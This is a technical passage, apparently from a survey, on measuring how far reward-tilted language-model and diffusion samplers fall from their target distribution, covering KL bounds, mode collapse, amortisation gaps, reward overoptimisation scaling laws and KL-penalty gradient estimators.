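The review task used GPT-2 Medium, and the other tasks used TinyStories. For stories and reviews, rejection sampling only had to accept each text with the probability that a classifier gave to the desired class. Collecting 2,000 exact stories took several hours, and collecting the reviews took less than an hour. For infilling, the averages cover 2,000 endings with one exact sample each, which is enough to estimate an average over prompts but not to judge any single prompt.

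The short infilling task gives the clearest evidence that PPO omits target outputs. PPO and the contrastive method have similar KL(q‖π*), at 0.52 and 0.47 nats, but PPO's KL(π*‖q) is about four times the contrastive method's. In the longer task, PPO has the second-lowest KL(q‖π*) of six methods but only the fourth-lowest KL(π*‖q). The effect is mild for toxic stories and absent for reviews, where PPO's KL(π*‖q) is smaller than its KL(q‖π*).

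The training loss may not be the only cause of the infilling results, because DPG and the contrastive method trained on exact target samples, while PPO trained only on its own outputs. Exact samples helped considerably in a separate test on toxic stories, where DPG reached 1.51 and 1.50 nats with them, compared with 2.35 and 2.48 with the same number of approximate samples.

All methods within a task shared one estimate of log Z. For stories and reviews, Zhao and colleagues obtained it from the midpoints of upper and lower bounds with K = 500. They note that an error in this estimate would not affect comparisons between methods. It would, however, affect comparisons between the two directions of KL divergence. An underestimate of 0.17 nats would lower every KL(q‖π*) by 0.17 and raise every KL(π*‖q) by the same amount. That is enough to explain the entire 0.34 difference between PPO's two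 divergences on toxic stories. The bounds were generally tight, so an error that large is unlikely there.

They also targeted the toxicity probability raised to the tenth power, which is equivalent to dividing λ by ten. They stated that exact samples were no longer available for this target, so they could not compute the upper bound. Rejection sampling would still work in principle, because a probability raised to the tenth power cannot exceed 1, but it would accept far fewer stories.

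This work introduced two-sided bounds for language models, drawing on bidirectional Monte Carlo, a 2015 technique for checking statistical estimates. Its experiments used small models and very short texts, and each ran on a single GPU. *Improving Constrained Language Generation via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* extends the generation method to targets that the base model rarely reaches, where twists get too little signal to learn from. Its method repeatedly trains the base model on outputs closer to the target, which makes the target easier to reach. The reported gains are in text quality.

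### Which metrics expose lost modes

Research on samplers for physics and statistics has tested the upper bound more widely. *Beyond ELBOs* (Blessing, Jia and colleagues, 2024) compared a dozen sampling methods on targets with known samples to find out which metrics detect mode collapse. One target was an equal mixture of 40 Gaussians in 50 dimensions, with log Z equal to 0.

| Method | Lower bound | Upper bound | Mode collapse |
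|---|---|---|---|
| Single bell curve | −3.7 | 164 | Yes |
| Adaptive mixture of bell curves | −1.7 | 240 | Yes |
| Monte Carlo diffusion | −185 | 44 | No |
| Denoising diffusion sampler | −13 | 292 | No |

The two collapsed methods have the best lower bounds in the table. The single bell curve's lower bound is −3.7, almost exactly −log 40, which is the value for a sampler that reproduces one of the 40 peaks perfectly and misses the rest. Blessing and colleagues concluded that neither the lower bound nor an estimate of Z from the sampler's own outputs is suitable for judging mode collapse.

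The upper bound correctly ranks Monte Carlo diffusion ahead of both collapsed methods, but it puts the denoising diffusion sampler last. For a diffusion sampler, the bound compares whole paths, so it is loose in the same way as path KL. Blessing and colleagues therefore warn against using it to compare different families of methods. On a set of clothing images, the single bell curve had a lower upper bound than most other methods, even though all its outputs belonged to one category.

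Effective sample size was less informative because it tended to be close to either 0 or 1 when the target had several peaks. A version computed from target samples was usually zero in high dimensions, which made it hard to tell moderate collapse from severe collapse. The Wasserstein distance and maximum mean discrepancy, which directly measure the distance between sets of samples, gave broadly consistent results, although both depend on the choice of similarity measure.

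Target samples can also estimate Z, by averaging 1/w over them and taking the reciprocal. For sampler A, response C has infinite weight, so it contributes zero to the average. The result is 1/(0.741/1.565) ≈ 2.111, the correct value. For the single bell curve, this estimate of log Z was off by 0.19 nats, compared with 3.66 for the estimate from the sampler's own outputs. Comparing the two estimates reveals the lost share. The method works poorly when the sampler often produces outputs that are very unlikely under the target. For the denoising diffusion sampler, it was off by 208 nats.

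Blessing and colleagues had neither target samples nor the true Z for their seven real statistical problems, so they reported the lower bound, although their own tests had shown that it can favour a collapsed sampler.

### The upper bound in later sampler research

Several later papers use the upper bound. *Adaptive Destruction Processes for Diffusion Samplers* (2025) computes each of its two bounds from 2,048 samples, and *Discrete diffusion samplers and bridges* uses its long reference run in the same way. *One-Step Diffusion Samplers via Self-Distillation and Deterministic Flow* (2025) reports the upper bound only for targets that can be sampled, so the comparison is missing for the targets that are hardest to explore.

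Kim, Seong and colleagues (2025), in *On scalable and efficient training of diffusion samplers*, show how much this omission can matter. On a 64-dimensional target with many peaks, a standard method, the path integral sampler, had the best lower bound at 321.9. Their own method, which uses a separate search to find peaks that the sampler rarely visits, scored 320.3. The upper bounds were 2,026 and 337, respectively. The path integral sampler would rank first on the lower bound alone, but the gap between its bounds was about a hundred times wider. In 128 dimensions, its lead on the lower bound grew to 29 nats, and its gap was still seven times wider.

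The same paper uses reference samples from earlier work for clusters of 13 and 55 atoms, and marks the resulting upper bounds with a different symbol because the samples are not exact. The average therefore need not be above log Z, and a sampler can score well by missing the same arrangements as the reference.

### When estimates of the bounds cross

Both bounds hold only in expectation, so an estimated lower bound can exceed an estimated upper bound. In the worked example with K = 100, the expected gap between the bounds is 0.067 nats, but a single estimate of either bound has a standard deviation of about 0.25. If a developer computes each bound once, the lower estimate exceeds the upper one roughly 40% of the time. Averaging over repeated runs, with a fresh target sample in each upper-bound run, makes this less common.

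Noise in the log-weights biases the estimate of log Z, and averaging over more samples does not remove the bias. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open CDLM*, a benchmark for diffusion models that generate text, that the log-weights of some models can only be estimated. Even if the errors in log w average zero, exponentiating them makes the average weight too large. If the errors are independent and normal with variance v, the estimate of log Z converges to a value v/2 too high as the batch grows. A standard deviation of 1 nat therefore adds 0.5 nats, and the supposed lower bound can exceed log Z. Adding samples then appears to tighten the bound but only exposes this bias.

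The single-sample bounds are safer in this respect because they average log w directly, so zero-mean errors cancel. If the bounds still cross by more than their standard errors can explain, the likely causes are noisy weights, reference samples that do not follow the target, or a bug in the code.

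## Where a sampler's amortisation error comes from

A sampler may be 2 nats from its target for several reasons. Its design may make the target unreachable, or one set of parameters may be unable to match the target on every prompt. Training may have stopped early or become unstable, or the sampler may rely on poor estimates of future reward. Each cause needs a different remedy, so a developer cannot choose a remedy from the distance alone. Experiments can distinguish some of the causes.

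### Family, shared parameters and training

*Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (Cremer, Li and Duvenaud, 2018) studies the first two causes in variational autoencoders (VAEs). A VAE has a generator, which turns a hidden code into an image, and an encoder, which predicts which codes could have produced a given image. The encoder is an amortised sampler. Its target is the exact distribution of codes given the image, which has the same form as π*, with the image as the prompt, the prior over codes as the base model, the log-probability of the image given the code as the reward, and λ = 1.

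A typical encoder returns a bell curve for each image, and the target may not be a bell curve. For one image or prompt, let q_best be the closest distribution to the target among all those that the sampler's design allows. Then

KL(q‖π*) = KL(q_best‖π*) + [KL(q‖π*) − KL(q_best‖π*)].

Cremer and colleagues call KL(q_best‖π*) the approximation gap and the bracketed term the amortisation gap, which is the extra divergence from using one network for all images instead of optimising a distribution for each. The amortisation error in earlier sections is the sum of the two gaps, so a sampler with a small amortisation gap can still be far from its target.

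Suppose a decoding rule excludes response C in the worked example. The closest remaining distribution to the target is sampler A, at 0.299 nats, and training cannot get any closer. A sampler that gives response A with probability 0.363 and response B with probability 0.637 is 0.390 nats from the target. Its approximation gap is 0.299 nats, and its amortisation gap is the remaining 0.091 nats.

The amortisation gap is easier to measure because it is the difference between two evidence lower bounds for the same prompt, so log Z cancels. A developer can copy the sampler, optimise the copy for a single prompt and see how far the bound rises. If the optimisation stops short of the optimum, the measured amortisation gap is too small and the approximation gap is too large by the same amount.

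Cremer and colleagues ran this test on 1,000 images of handwritten digits, 1,000 of clothing and 100 simplified colour photographs. They estimated log Z by annealing, which moves samples gradually from the prior to the target. On simulated images, upper and lower bounds on log Z agreed to within 0.1 nats for digits and clothing and 1 nat for photographs. The table gives the gaps in nats for VAEs with a simple Gaussian family and with a more flexible one.

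| Images | Simple: approximation | Simple: amortisation | Flexible: approximation | Flexible: amortisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1.43 | 1.34 | 1.44 | 1.41 |
| Clothing | 3.06 | 4.22 | 1.69 | 4.66 |
| Photographs | 14.75 | 37.47 | 1.60 | 42.12 |

The amortisation gap is larger than the approximation gap for images of clothing and for photographs. This may not carry over to alignment, because a VAE's target changes during training. The generator learns to produce targets that the encoder's family of distributions can fit, and generators with more layers had smaller approximation gaps. In alignment, the base model and the reward are fixed, so the target cannot adapt to the sampler.

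A more flexible family can also reduce the amortisation gap. In a separate test on digits, Cremer and colleagues kept the generator fixed and retrained very simple encoders. Replacing a Gaussian with a normalising flow reduced the approximation gap from 1.91 to 0.43 nats and the amortisation gap from 43.22 to 12.86 nats. The flow's extra parameters also gave the encoder more capacity, so an improvement from a richer family does not prove that the old family was the main problem.

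### Separating shared parameters from unfinished training

*Mind the Gap when Conditioning Amortised Inference in Sequential Latent-Variable Models* (2021) attributes the amortisation gap to how well the amortised search for a good distribution succeeds. That search can fail because one network cannot serve every prompt or because training has not found the network's best parameters. To separate these, let q_shared be the sampler with the best single set of parameters for all prompts. Averaged over prompts, the error is then the sum of

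- the approximation gap,
- the extra distance of q_shared beyond q_best,
- the extra distance of the trained sampler beyond q_shared.

Suppose there are two equally common prompts, both with the responses and base probabilities of the worked example. The first has the usual rewards. Every response to the second has the same reward, so its target is the base model. A sampler that can represent any distribution but ignores the prompt does best with a distribution proportional to p·exp(r), which has half the usual tilt. It is 0.227 nats from the first target and 0.124 from the second, an average of 0.176, all of it due to using one distribution for both prompts. If training never moves the sampler from the base model, the average is 0.264 nats, and unfinished training accounts for the extra 0.088. The untrained sampler matches the second target exactly, however, so training makes it worse on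 that prompt. The part of the error due to unfinished training can therefore be negative for a single prompt, although its average over prompts cannot be.

A larger network usually reduces the error that comes from sharing one network across inputs. When Cremer and colleagues increased the encoder's hidden layers from 200 units to 500, the amortisation gap for the simple family on clothing images fell from 4.22 to 3.09 nats. But encoders also overfitted their training images, while the approximation gap was about the same on new images. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) argues that too little capacity widens the gap on training data and too much hurts generalisation. A developer should therefore measure the error on prompts not used in training.

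The approximation gap of a language model that writes one token at a time comes mainly from the limits of its network, since its output layer can express practically any distribution over the next token. Masked diffusion models start with every token hidden and reveal the text over several steps. They are more obviously restricted, because they draw the tokens revealed in the same step independently. Suppose a model reveals two tokens at once, the base model makes "aa", "ab", "ba" and "bb" equally likely, and the reward strongly favours matching letters. The target is then split almost evenly between "aa" and "bb". Independent draws cannot produce both pairs without also producing mismatches, so the sampler with the smallest KL(q‖π*) writes one of the pairs almost every time. Even with perfect training, this sampler is about 0.69 nats from the target and almost never writes the other pair,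 which makes up about half of the target.

### How an error in estimated value becomes an error in the output

Many samplers steer an unfinished response by estimating its value,

v(y_≤t) = log E_p[exp(r/λ) | y_≤t],

which is the logarithm of the ideal twist function. If the sampler draws each token in proportion to p·exp(v̂), with v̂ = v + e, the probability of the next token differs from the target's by the factor

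q(y_t | y_<t) / π*(y_t | y_<t) = exp(e(y_≤t)) / E_π*[exp(e(y_≤t))],

where the average in the denominator is over the target's next tokens. An error that is the same for every possible next token cancels. Only differences between the errors matter.

If the errors at a step are normally distributed under the target with standard deviation s, the step adds s²/2 nats to KL(π*‖q). An s of 0.1 adds only 0.005 nats per token, but that comes to 2.5 nats over 500 tokens.

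Estimates from base completions also tend to be too low, for the same reason as log Ẑ. The bias is worst for unfinished responses whose high rewards are rare, so it does not cancel when the sampler compares responses. Suppose that in the worked example the sampler first chooses between A and "B or C", then between B and C. The exact value of "B or C" is 2.49. If it is estimated from ten base completions, there is a 35% chance that none of them is C, and the estimate is then 2.00. A sampler using that estimate chooses "B or C" 45% of the time instead of 57%. Even if it then chooses between B and C with the exact probabilities, the probability of C falls from 0.259 to 0.203.

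Learning the values in advance avoids drawing completions during generation, but it does not necessarily remove the error. In *Contrastive Distribution Matching for Amortized Sequential Monte Carlo in Discrete Diffusion*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) point out that the usual regression trains the value network on samples from the base model. The network can then be wrong in the regions that matter most for the target, because few training samples come from them. Their contrastive method trains on approximate target samples instead, but they note that these samples can be poor when rewards are sparse or noisy.

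### The total-variation bound

Madhow, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment*, bound the effect of value errors on the final output. They use total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of outputs. It ranges from 0 to 1. If |r/λ| never exceeds B, then

TV(q, π*) ≤ (e^(2B)/2)·√(Σ_t E_p[(v̂_t − v_t)²]).

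The square root is the total value error, which combines the mean squared errors at all steps. These means are taken over base samples, but the ratio π*/p can be as large as e^(2B), so a bound of this kind has to allow for errors concentrated on outputs that are rare under the base model and common under the target.

| B | e^(2B)/2 | Total value error at which the bound reaches 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 | 0.27 |
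| 2 | 27 | 0.037 |
| 5 | 11,013 | 0.00009 |
| 10 | 243 million | 0.000000004 |

A bound of 1 is uninformative, because total variation distance cannot exceed 1. At B = 5, a process with 100 steps would need typical errors below 0.000009 at each step for the bound to fall below 1. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, B is 1/λ, so B = 5 corresponds to λ = 0.2.

A sampler can be close to its target even when the bound is useless. In the worked example, subtracting 1 from every reward leaves the target unchanged and gives B = 2. The estimate of 2.00 for "B or C" is wrong by 0.49 on a branch with base probability 0.1, so the total value error is 0.156 and the bound is 4.3, while the actual total variation distance is 0.12. KL(π*‖q) can be infinite even when the total variation distance is small, since a sampler can be within 0.01 of its target in total variation and still never produce outputs that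 hold 1% of the target's probability.

The bound assumes the sampler draws exactly from the distribution v̂ defines. Madhow and colleagues show that rejection sampling can do this, but it may need up to e^(2B) proposals per step. Their faster method learns a cutoff for each unfinished output and always accepts proposals whose estimated value exceeds it. This adds a sampling error, which the user controls through the cutoff. The distance to the target is at most the sum of this error and the effect of the value error. On a two-dimensional mixture, the method matched best-of-N's alignment strength with a seventh as many queries to the base model.

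### A grid with a known target

On a small problem, researchers can compute the whole target and see which kind of error a sampler makes. Kim (2026), in *VGAS*, tested samplers for masked diffusion models on a 64 by 64 grid. The table gives each sampler's average reward and its earth-mover distance (a Wasserstein distance) from the target. The distance listed for the target itself is not zero, presumably because the comparison uses finite samples.

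| Samples from | Average reward | Earth-mover distance |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | −14.146 | 0.2678 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo | −0.331 | 0.1237 |
| Gradient guidance | −2.165 | 0.0765 |
| Gradient guidance with less noise | −0.059 | 0.0254 |
| Kim's full method | −0.134 | 0.0249 |
| Target | −0.120 | 0.0157 |

Sequential Monte Carlo nearly matches the target's reward, but its samples collapse onto a few points. Ordinary gradient guidance has a much lower reward but is closer to the target by this distance. The less noisy version has a higher reward than the target, and a reward curve would make this look like an improvement.

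The collapse comes from resampling, which can fill a finite population with copies of a few outputs. Different runs may still settle on different outputs, so a developer who wants the distribution of a single output should also compare outputs across runs.

Common diversity measures can miss this kind of collapse. In DNA design, Kim found that the average distance between pairs of sequences did not reveal it, while the distance to the nearest other sequence and the share of distinct sequences did. For example, if 1,000 outputs consist of 100 copies each of ten unrelated sequences, only about 10% of pairs are identical, so the average distance falls by about a tenth. But the nearest-neighbour distance is zero, and only 1% of the outputs are distinct.

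### Tilting towards reward twice

A sampler can also target the wrong distribution. In *Diffusion Tree Sampling for Inference Time Adaptation of Crystal Generative Models*, Levy, Jain and colleagues (2026) search over unfinished outputs and favour branches with high estimated value. For efficiency, they draw new branches from a model already conditioned on a desired property. If the search then applies the full factor exp(r/λ), it counts the preference for that property twice.

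One example is a mixture of four equal bell curves along a line, with a reward that increases to the right. The proposal already favoured the right-hand side. Without a correction, the two left-hand peaks lost about 85% of their probability and the rightmost peak overshot by 21%. Multiplying each weight by the ratio of the base probability to the proposal probability brought every peak to within a few percent of its correct share.

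In the worked example, suppose the proposal is already the exact target and the sampler applies exp(r/λ) again. The sampler ends up 0.80 nats from the target, further than the unchanged base model at 0.527. The mistake can still look attractive, because the probability of C rises from 0.259 to 0.837 and the average reward from 0.83 to 1.81. All of this error is wrong strength, since the result is the exact target for half the chosen λ.

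A real proposal usually changes the shape as well. Levy and colleagues searched for crystals with a bulk modulus (resistance to compression) near 300 gigapascals, using a proposal conditioned on high density. Density and bulk modulus are correlated, but many crystals near the target modulus are not especially dense. The table shows the number of new, stable crystals within 30 gigapascals of the target. The last column gives the distance between their densities and those of training crystals in the same modulus range.

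| Method | Crystals near target | Density distance |
|---|---|---|
| Search with the base model | 237 | 2.80 |
| Dense proposal without search | 61 | 4.72 |
| Search with dense proposal, uncorrected | 302 | 4.31 |
| Search with dense proposal, corrected | 260 | 2.15 |

The correction reduced the number of useful crystals by 14% and halved the density distance. A developer comparing only the number of successes would have chosen the uncorrected version. The training crystals only stand in for the target, so the last column does not measure the amortisation error itself.

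Kim deliberately leaves the correction out of VGAS and works out what the sampler then targets. With a fixed selection temperature, the strength of the tilt is the sum of the contributions from guidance and selection. The result is approximately a reward-tilted distribution with a smaller λ than selection alone would give, and the bound on the remaining shape error grows with sequence length. When the temperature adapts at each step, as in the full method, the target also depends on the path by which the model reached an output. Comparing such a sampler with π* at the nominal λ includes this change of target as part of the measured amortisation error.

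### What recent work on amortised samplers measures

Choi, Mittal and colleagues (2026) provide unusually direct evidence about training failures in *Reinforced Sequential Monte Carlo for Amortised Sampling*. They trained diffusion samplers with trajectory balance, a loss that pushes the importance weights of all sampling paths towards a common value. The basic version trains the sampler only on its own paths, so it can reduce the loss while missing whole regions of the target. Their additions include a buffer of past samples, reweighted to resemble the target, and new samples from sequential Monte Carlo. The table shows results on mixtures of 40 bell curves. The Sinkhorn distance approximates the earth-mover distance.

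| Dimensions | Training samples | Lower bound | Upper bound | Sinkhorn distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Sampler's own | −2.29 | 273 | 607 |
| 2 | With buffer | −2.37 | 0.88 | 6.5 |
| 5 | Sampler's own | −5.19 | 3,157 | 3,110 |
| 5 | With buffer and sequential Monte Carlo | −11.46 | 2.3 | 83 |

In two dimensions, the buffer barely changed the lower bound but cut the upper bound from 273 to 0.88. The buffer changes the sampler's training data but not the family of distributions it can represent. The original failure therefore came mainly from training, since the same kind of sampler could cover the target when trained on suitable examples.

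The five-dimensional result is less clear. The sampler with better coverage has a lower bound that is 6.3 nats worse, so its KL(q‖π*), measured over whole paths, is higher by the same amount. But its upper bound and Sinkhorn distance are much better. Whether training reduced the error therefore depends on which direction of KL the developer cares about.

Results can also vary widely between training runs. On a robot-control target, samplers trained with sequential Monte Carlo but no buffer had a mean Sinkhorn distance of 64 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 104. Adding the buffer reduced the mean to 0.39 and the standard deviation to 0.44. A single run without the buffer would have given little idea of how well the method usually works.

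Comparisons with the target become rarer as the tasks become more realistic. Lee and colleagues, who train one-step and few-step image generators, measured KL from the target on a two-dimensional mixture of eight Gaussians, where their method had the lowest KL of those compared. For images, they reported the reward used in training, scores from other reward models, and diversity. With one generator, their method raised the aesthetic score from 4.80 to 6.61 and lowered a diversity score from 0.83 to 0.75. A method that follows the reward gradient directly reached a similar aesthetic score, 6.58, but its diversity fell to 0.55. This is good evidence that their method preserves more variety at a similar reward. It doesn't show whether 0.75 is too low, because the target's diversity is unknown and could be below the base model's.

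Their training also aims at a slightly different distribution from π*. The method blurs a finite set of base samples to estimate how the base model's density changes from point to point, so even perfect training would reach a reward-tilted version of the blurred base. Suppose the base is a standard normal, the reward is the output itself, λ = 1, and the blur has a standard deviation of 0.5. The true target has mean 1 and variance 1, while the blurred target has mean 1.25 and variance 1.25. They are only 0.045 nats apart, but more training cannot close the gap. Lee and colleagues warn that errors from using finite samples are a particular concern in high dimensions.

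The contrastive method of Kim, Yoon and colleagues trains its value network to reduce a KL divergence from the target. Their main experiments, on text, DNA and proteins, compare methods by reward, a second reward not used in training, diversity and text quality. The second reward helps detect a sampler that exploits flaws in the first. But a sampler can score well on both rewards while producing only some of the target's outputs, and diversity measures may not reveal the omission.

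A developer can test a language model exactly by choosing prompts with a short, closed list of possible answers and summing over all of them, as Hu and colleagues could with random integers. Optimising a copy of the model for each prompt then separates the approximation gap from the rest of the error. But short answers involve few steps, so this test gives little information about value errors that accumulate over hundreds of tokens.

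## How KL budgets and reward curves can mislead

Most papers on aligned language models report a reward curve but neither log Z nor a distance from the target. Some also set a KL budget, an upper limit on KL from the base model. A poor sampler is only one of several possible reasons for a curve to bend or fall short of the frontier.

### Gold and proxy rewards

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied how far a language model can be optimised against a learned reward before its outputs get worse. Human ratings were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller "proxy" models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised a language model against a proxy, using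 either best-of-N or PPO, and scored the results with the gold model.

Gold reward first rose and then fell. With d = √KL(q‖p), the curves that fitted best were

best-of-N: d·(α − β·d),

PPO: d·(α − β·log d),

where α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and the second at d = exp(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

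The smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and results for single prompts are more erratic. For a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water, best-of-10 selected "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 selected a sentence about a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. Best-of-30,000 selected an answer about a pothole, and the gold score rose to 0.55.

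PPO used far more KL than best-of-N, both to raise the gold reward and to lower it. Gao and colleagues therefore warned against using KL to compare how much different methods have optimised. Some changes to a model raise KL without affecting the gold or proxy reward, while a small, targeted change can alter behaviour substantially and add little KL. The two methods looked much more alike on a plot of gold reward against proxy reward.

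These curves do not measure amortisation error, because almost all the PPO runs had no KL penalty, and without one there is no target of the form π*. In the few runs with a penalty, the model reached a higher proxy reward at the same KL, which put it closer to the proxy's frontier, but its gold reward was not measurably better. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

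The PPO formula also fits methods such as DPO, which train no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by GPT-4's preferences and found that the formula had half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d, the best-of-N formula, fitted about as well. The shape of a fitted curve is therefore poor evidence of which method produced it, let alone of why it bends.

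Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, added the amount of preference data. In their theoretical model, the gold rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They prove that the gain in gold reward is at most

σ·√(2·min(K, log(1 + 2aM))),

where K is the mean KL from the base, M is the number of comparisons in the training data and a is the share of all responses that could answer a given prompt.

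The limit involving K follows from the evidence lower bound. For normal rewards, log Z at tilt t equals t times the mean reward plus t²σ²/2, so the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every t. Minimizing this bound over t gives σ√(2K). The other limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. The data give no information about any other responses, and the highest of 2M normal draws grows only as the square root of log(2M). In this model, KL beyond roughly log(aM) nats therefore brings no further gain.

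### Three methods against the estimated frontier

Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared best-of-N, PPO and GRPO with their estimated frontier. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) is a reinforcement learning method that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. They used Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, for the safety task and Pythia-1B for summarisation. They varied N up to 10,000 for best-of-N and plotted successive checkpoints of each PPO or GRPO run.

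Best-of-N was on or near the frontier throughout, while PPO and GRPO were well below it. The table gives the largest gain in average reward that each method reached within the frontier's KL range.

| Task | Estimated limit | Best-of-N | Best GRPO run | Best PPO run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 2.764 | 2.722 | 2.117 | 2.084 |
| Summarisation | 0.387 | 0.385 | 0.282 | 0.214 |

The near-tie between best-of-N and the limit in this table is largely a result of how the limit is estimated, because the estimate at high KL depends mostly on the highest-scoring of 10,000 outputs. The agreement at lower KL is more informative. As explained earlier, the estimated limit is also too low at high KL, so PPO and GRPO may fall further short of the true limit there than the table shows.

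Poor tuning could explain part of the shortfall. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tried 13 configurations of each training method for safety and 15 for summarisation. PPO's highest gains ranged from 0.92 to 2.08 on safety and from 0.01 to 0.21 on summarisation, so a better configuration could well exist. GRPO's safety runs were all between 1.89 and 2.12, so more tuning of the same settings would probably not bring it close to 2.72.

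The KL measurements are another possible source of error. Monteiro Paes and colleagues used the estimator of Beirami and colleagues for best-of-N, but they do not state which one they used for PPO and GRPO. An estimator that underestimates KL, as k3 can, would move the trained models towards the frontier and hide part of the gap. An estimator could create the gap only by overestimating KL. Even that would not explain why a run that levelled off within the KL range had a low reward, because an error in KL changes a point's horizontal position but not its reward. Most of the PPO runs also appear to have used a sampling temperature of 0.7. If their KL compares two models that are both sharpened to that temperature, the frontier of the unsharpened base model is the wrong limit for them.

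The published figures do show a large amortisation error in at least one case, although the following calculation is not in the paper. The best GRPO safety run had a penalty of λ = 0.02. Best-of-10,000 gained 2.722 in reward at a KL of at most 8.21 nats, so with that penalty it improves the training objective by at least 2.722 − 0.02 × 8.21 = 2.558. The GRPO run improves it by at most 2.117, even if its KL were zero. The exact target scores at least as well as best-of-N, so the GRPO model is at least

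(2.558 − 2.117)/0.02 ≈ 22 nats

from its target. Implementations of GRPO often rescale rewards, which changes the effective penalty, but the result stays positive for any effective penalty below about 0.07. For the best GRPO run on summarisation, which had a penalty of 0.07, the same calculation gives a negative number and so no information.

### Three explanations for one bend

If true quality stops rising as KL grows, the reward may be flawed, the sampler may not match its target, or the KL estimate may be drifting from the true KL.

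A flawed reward can make true quality rise and then fall as KL from the base model grows, even when sampling is exact. Suppose the reward model in the worked example still gives responses A, B and C scores of 0, 1 and 2, but C is worthless. True quality is then the probability of B. With exact sampling, and so zero amortisation error throughout, this probability rises from 0.09 under the base model to 0.32 at 1.27 nats, then falls to 0.14 at 3.67 nats.

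Random noise in the reward is not enough to cause such a fall. Gao and colleagues show that if the gold reward is normally distributed and the proxy adds independent normal noise, the expected gold reward keeps rising with the proxy reward, but more slowly. They attribute the fall mainly to optimisation moving outputs away from the kind of responses the reward model was trained on.

Some errors in a reward model leave its training loss unchanged. Monteiro Paes and colleagues give the example of raters who compare step-by-step answers only with each other, and direct answers only with each other. Adding a constant M to every reward in the first group and subtracting it from every reward in the second would not change the reward difference between any two answers the raters compared. But it would multiply the odds of a step-by-step answer under the target by exp(2M/λ), which is about 55 when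 M = 0.1 and λ = 0.05.

A poor sampler can flatten the curve even when the reward is perfect. Suppose response B stands for 100 equally likely phrasings, all equally good, and the sampler never produces C. The sampler reaches its highest possible reward, 1, by always giving B, at a KL of 2.41 nats. If training then narrows B to a single phrasing, KL rises by log 100 to 7.01 nats while the reward stays at 1.

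When quality is plotted against KL, a bad KL estimate distorts the horizontal axis. In the earlier bell-curve example, k2 computed on whole responses gives 17.5 nats when the true KL is 5, so a steadily rising curve would look flatter than it is. An underestimate compresses the axis and can make a gradual decline look abrupt. But as long as the estimate rises whenever the true KL does, it cannot make a rise in quality look like a fall. Plotting quality against training steps removes the distortion.

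| Cause | Reward used in training | Distance from the target for that reward | Two sound KL estimators and the plotted one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed reward | Keeps rising | Small | Agree |
| Poor sampler | Levels off too early | Large | Agree |
| Drifting KL estimate | Has no matching bend when plotted against training steps | Unaffected, if computed with a sound estimator | Disagree |

More than one cause can be present, and the third column needs a sound estimate of log Z.

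A developer can also test the reward without training anything, by weighting base outputs, as described earlier, to estimate the true quality an exact sampler would achieve. Aouad and colleagues did this with 8,192 responses per prompt, a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. With that many responses, the weighting is reliable only at KL divergences well below about 9 nats. With noiseless labels, peak gold reward closely followed a straight line in √log M under both this weighting and best-of-N. For the smallest proxy, the line explained 99% of the variation under each method, although a line in log M fit almost as well. The similar results from the two methods suggest that errors in the reward limited quality whether or not the outputs followed the target.

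True quality and KL from the base do not show whether a poor result comes from a flawed reward or a poor sampler. Any sampler q that gives some probability to every output of the base p is the exact target for the reward λ·log(q/p) plus any constant. Sampler B, for example, is 0.299 nats from the target for the correct rewards of 0, 1 and 2, but it is the exact target for a reward model that scores the three responses 0, −0.25 and 1.55. A developer could reach sampler B either by training badly on the correct rewards or by training perfectly on that reward model. The outputs would have the same distribution in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowing which reward was used in training.

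Sampling closer to the target can reduce quality when the reward is flawed. With the worthless response C and λ = 0.25, an exact sampler has a quality of 0.14. A sampler that never produces C but otherwise matches the target is 1.81 nats from it and has a quality of 0.85. Aminian and colleagues separate sampling error from reward error by comparing soft best-of-N under a proxy reward with the target for the true reward. They find that over-optimisation harms soft best-of-N less than ordinary best-of-N, especially when the proxy is poor.

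### Penalties that change the target

The training code may also be aiming at a distribution other than the stated π*. Shah and colleagues examined how the KL penalty enters training. If k is an estimator of KL(q‖p), the gradient of its average with respect to the model's parameters has two parts:

∇E_q[k] = E_q[∇k] + E_q[k·∇log q].

An unbiased estimator of KL divergence can give a biased gradient when a library computes only one of the gradient's two parts. The first part comes from the change in the estimator's value on fixed responses, and the second from the change in how often the model produces each response. Libraries that add the estimator to the loss compute only the first part, because automatic differentiation does not pass through the sampling step. Libraries that subtract it from the reward compute only the second.

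| Estimator | Where it enters | Gradient of KL(q‖p) | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | Reward | Unbiased | Stable |
| k1 | Loss | Biased | Unstable |
| k3 | Reward | Biased | Collapsed |
| k3 | Loss | Biased | Stable |

For k1, the first part of the gradient averages to zero. Putting k1 in the reward therefore gives the full gradient, while putting it in the loss adds noise but no penalty.

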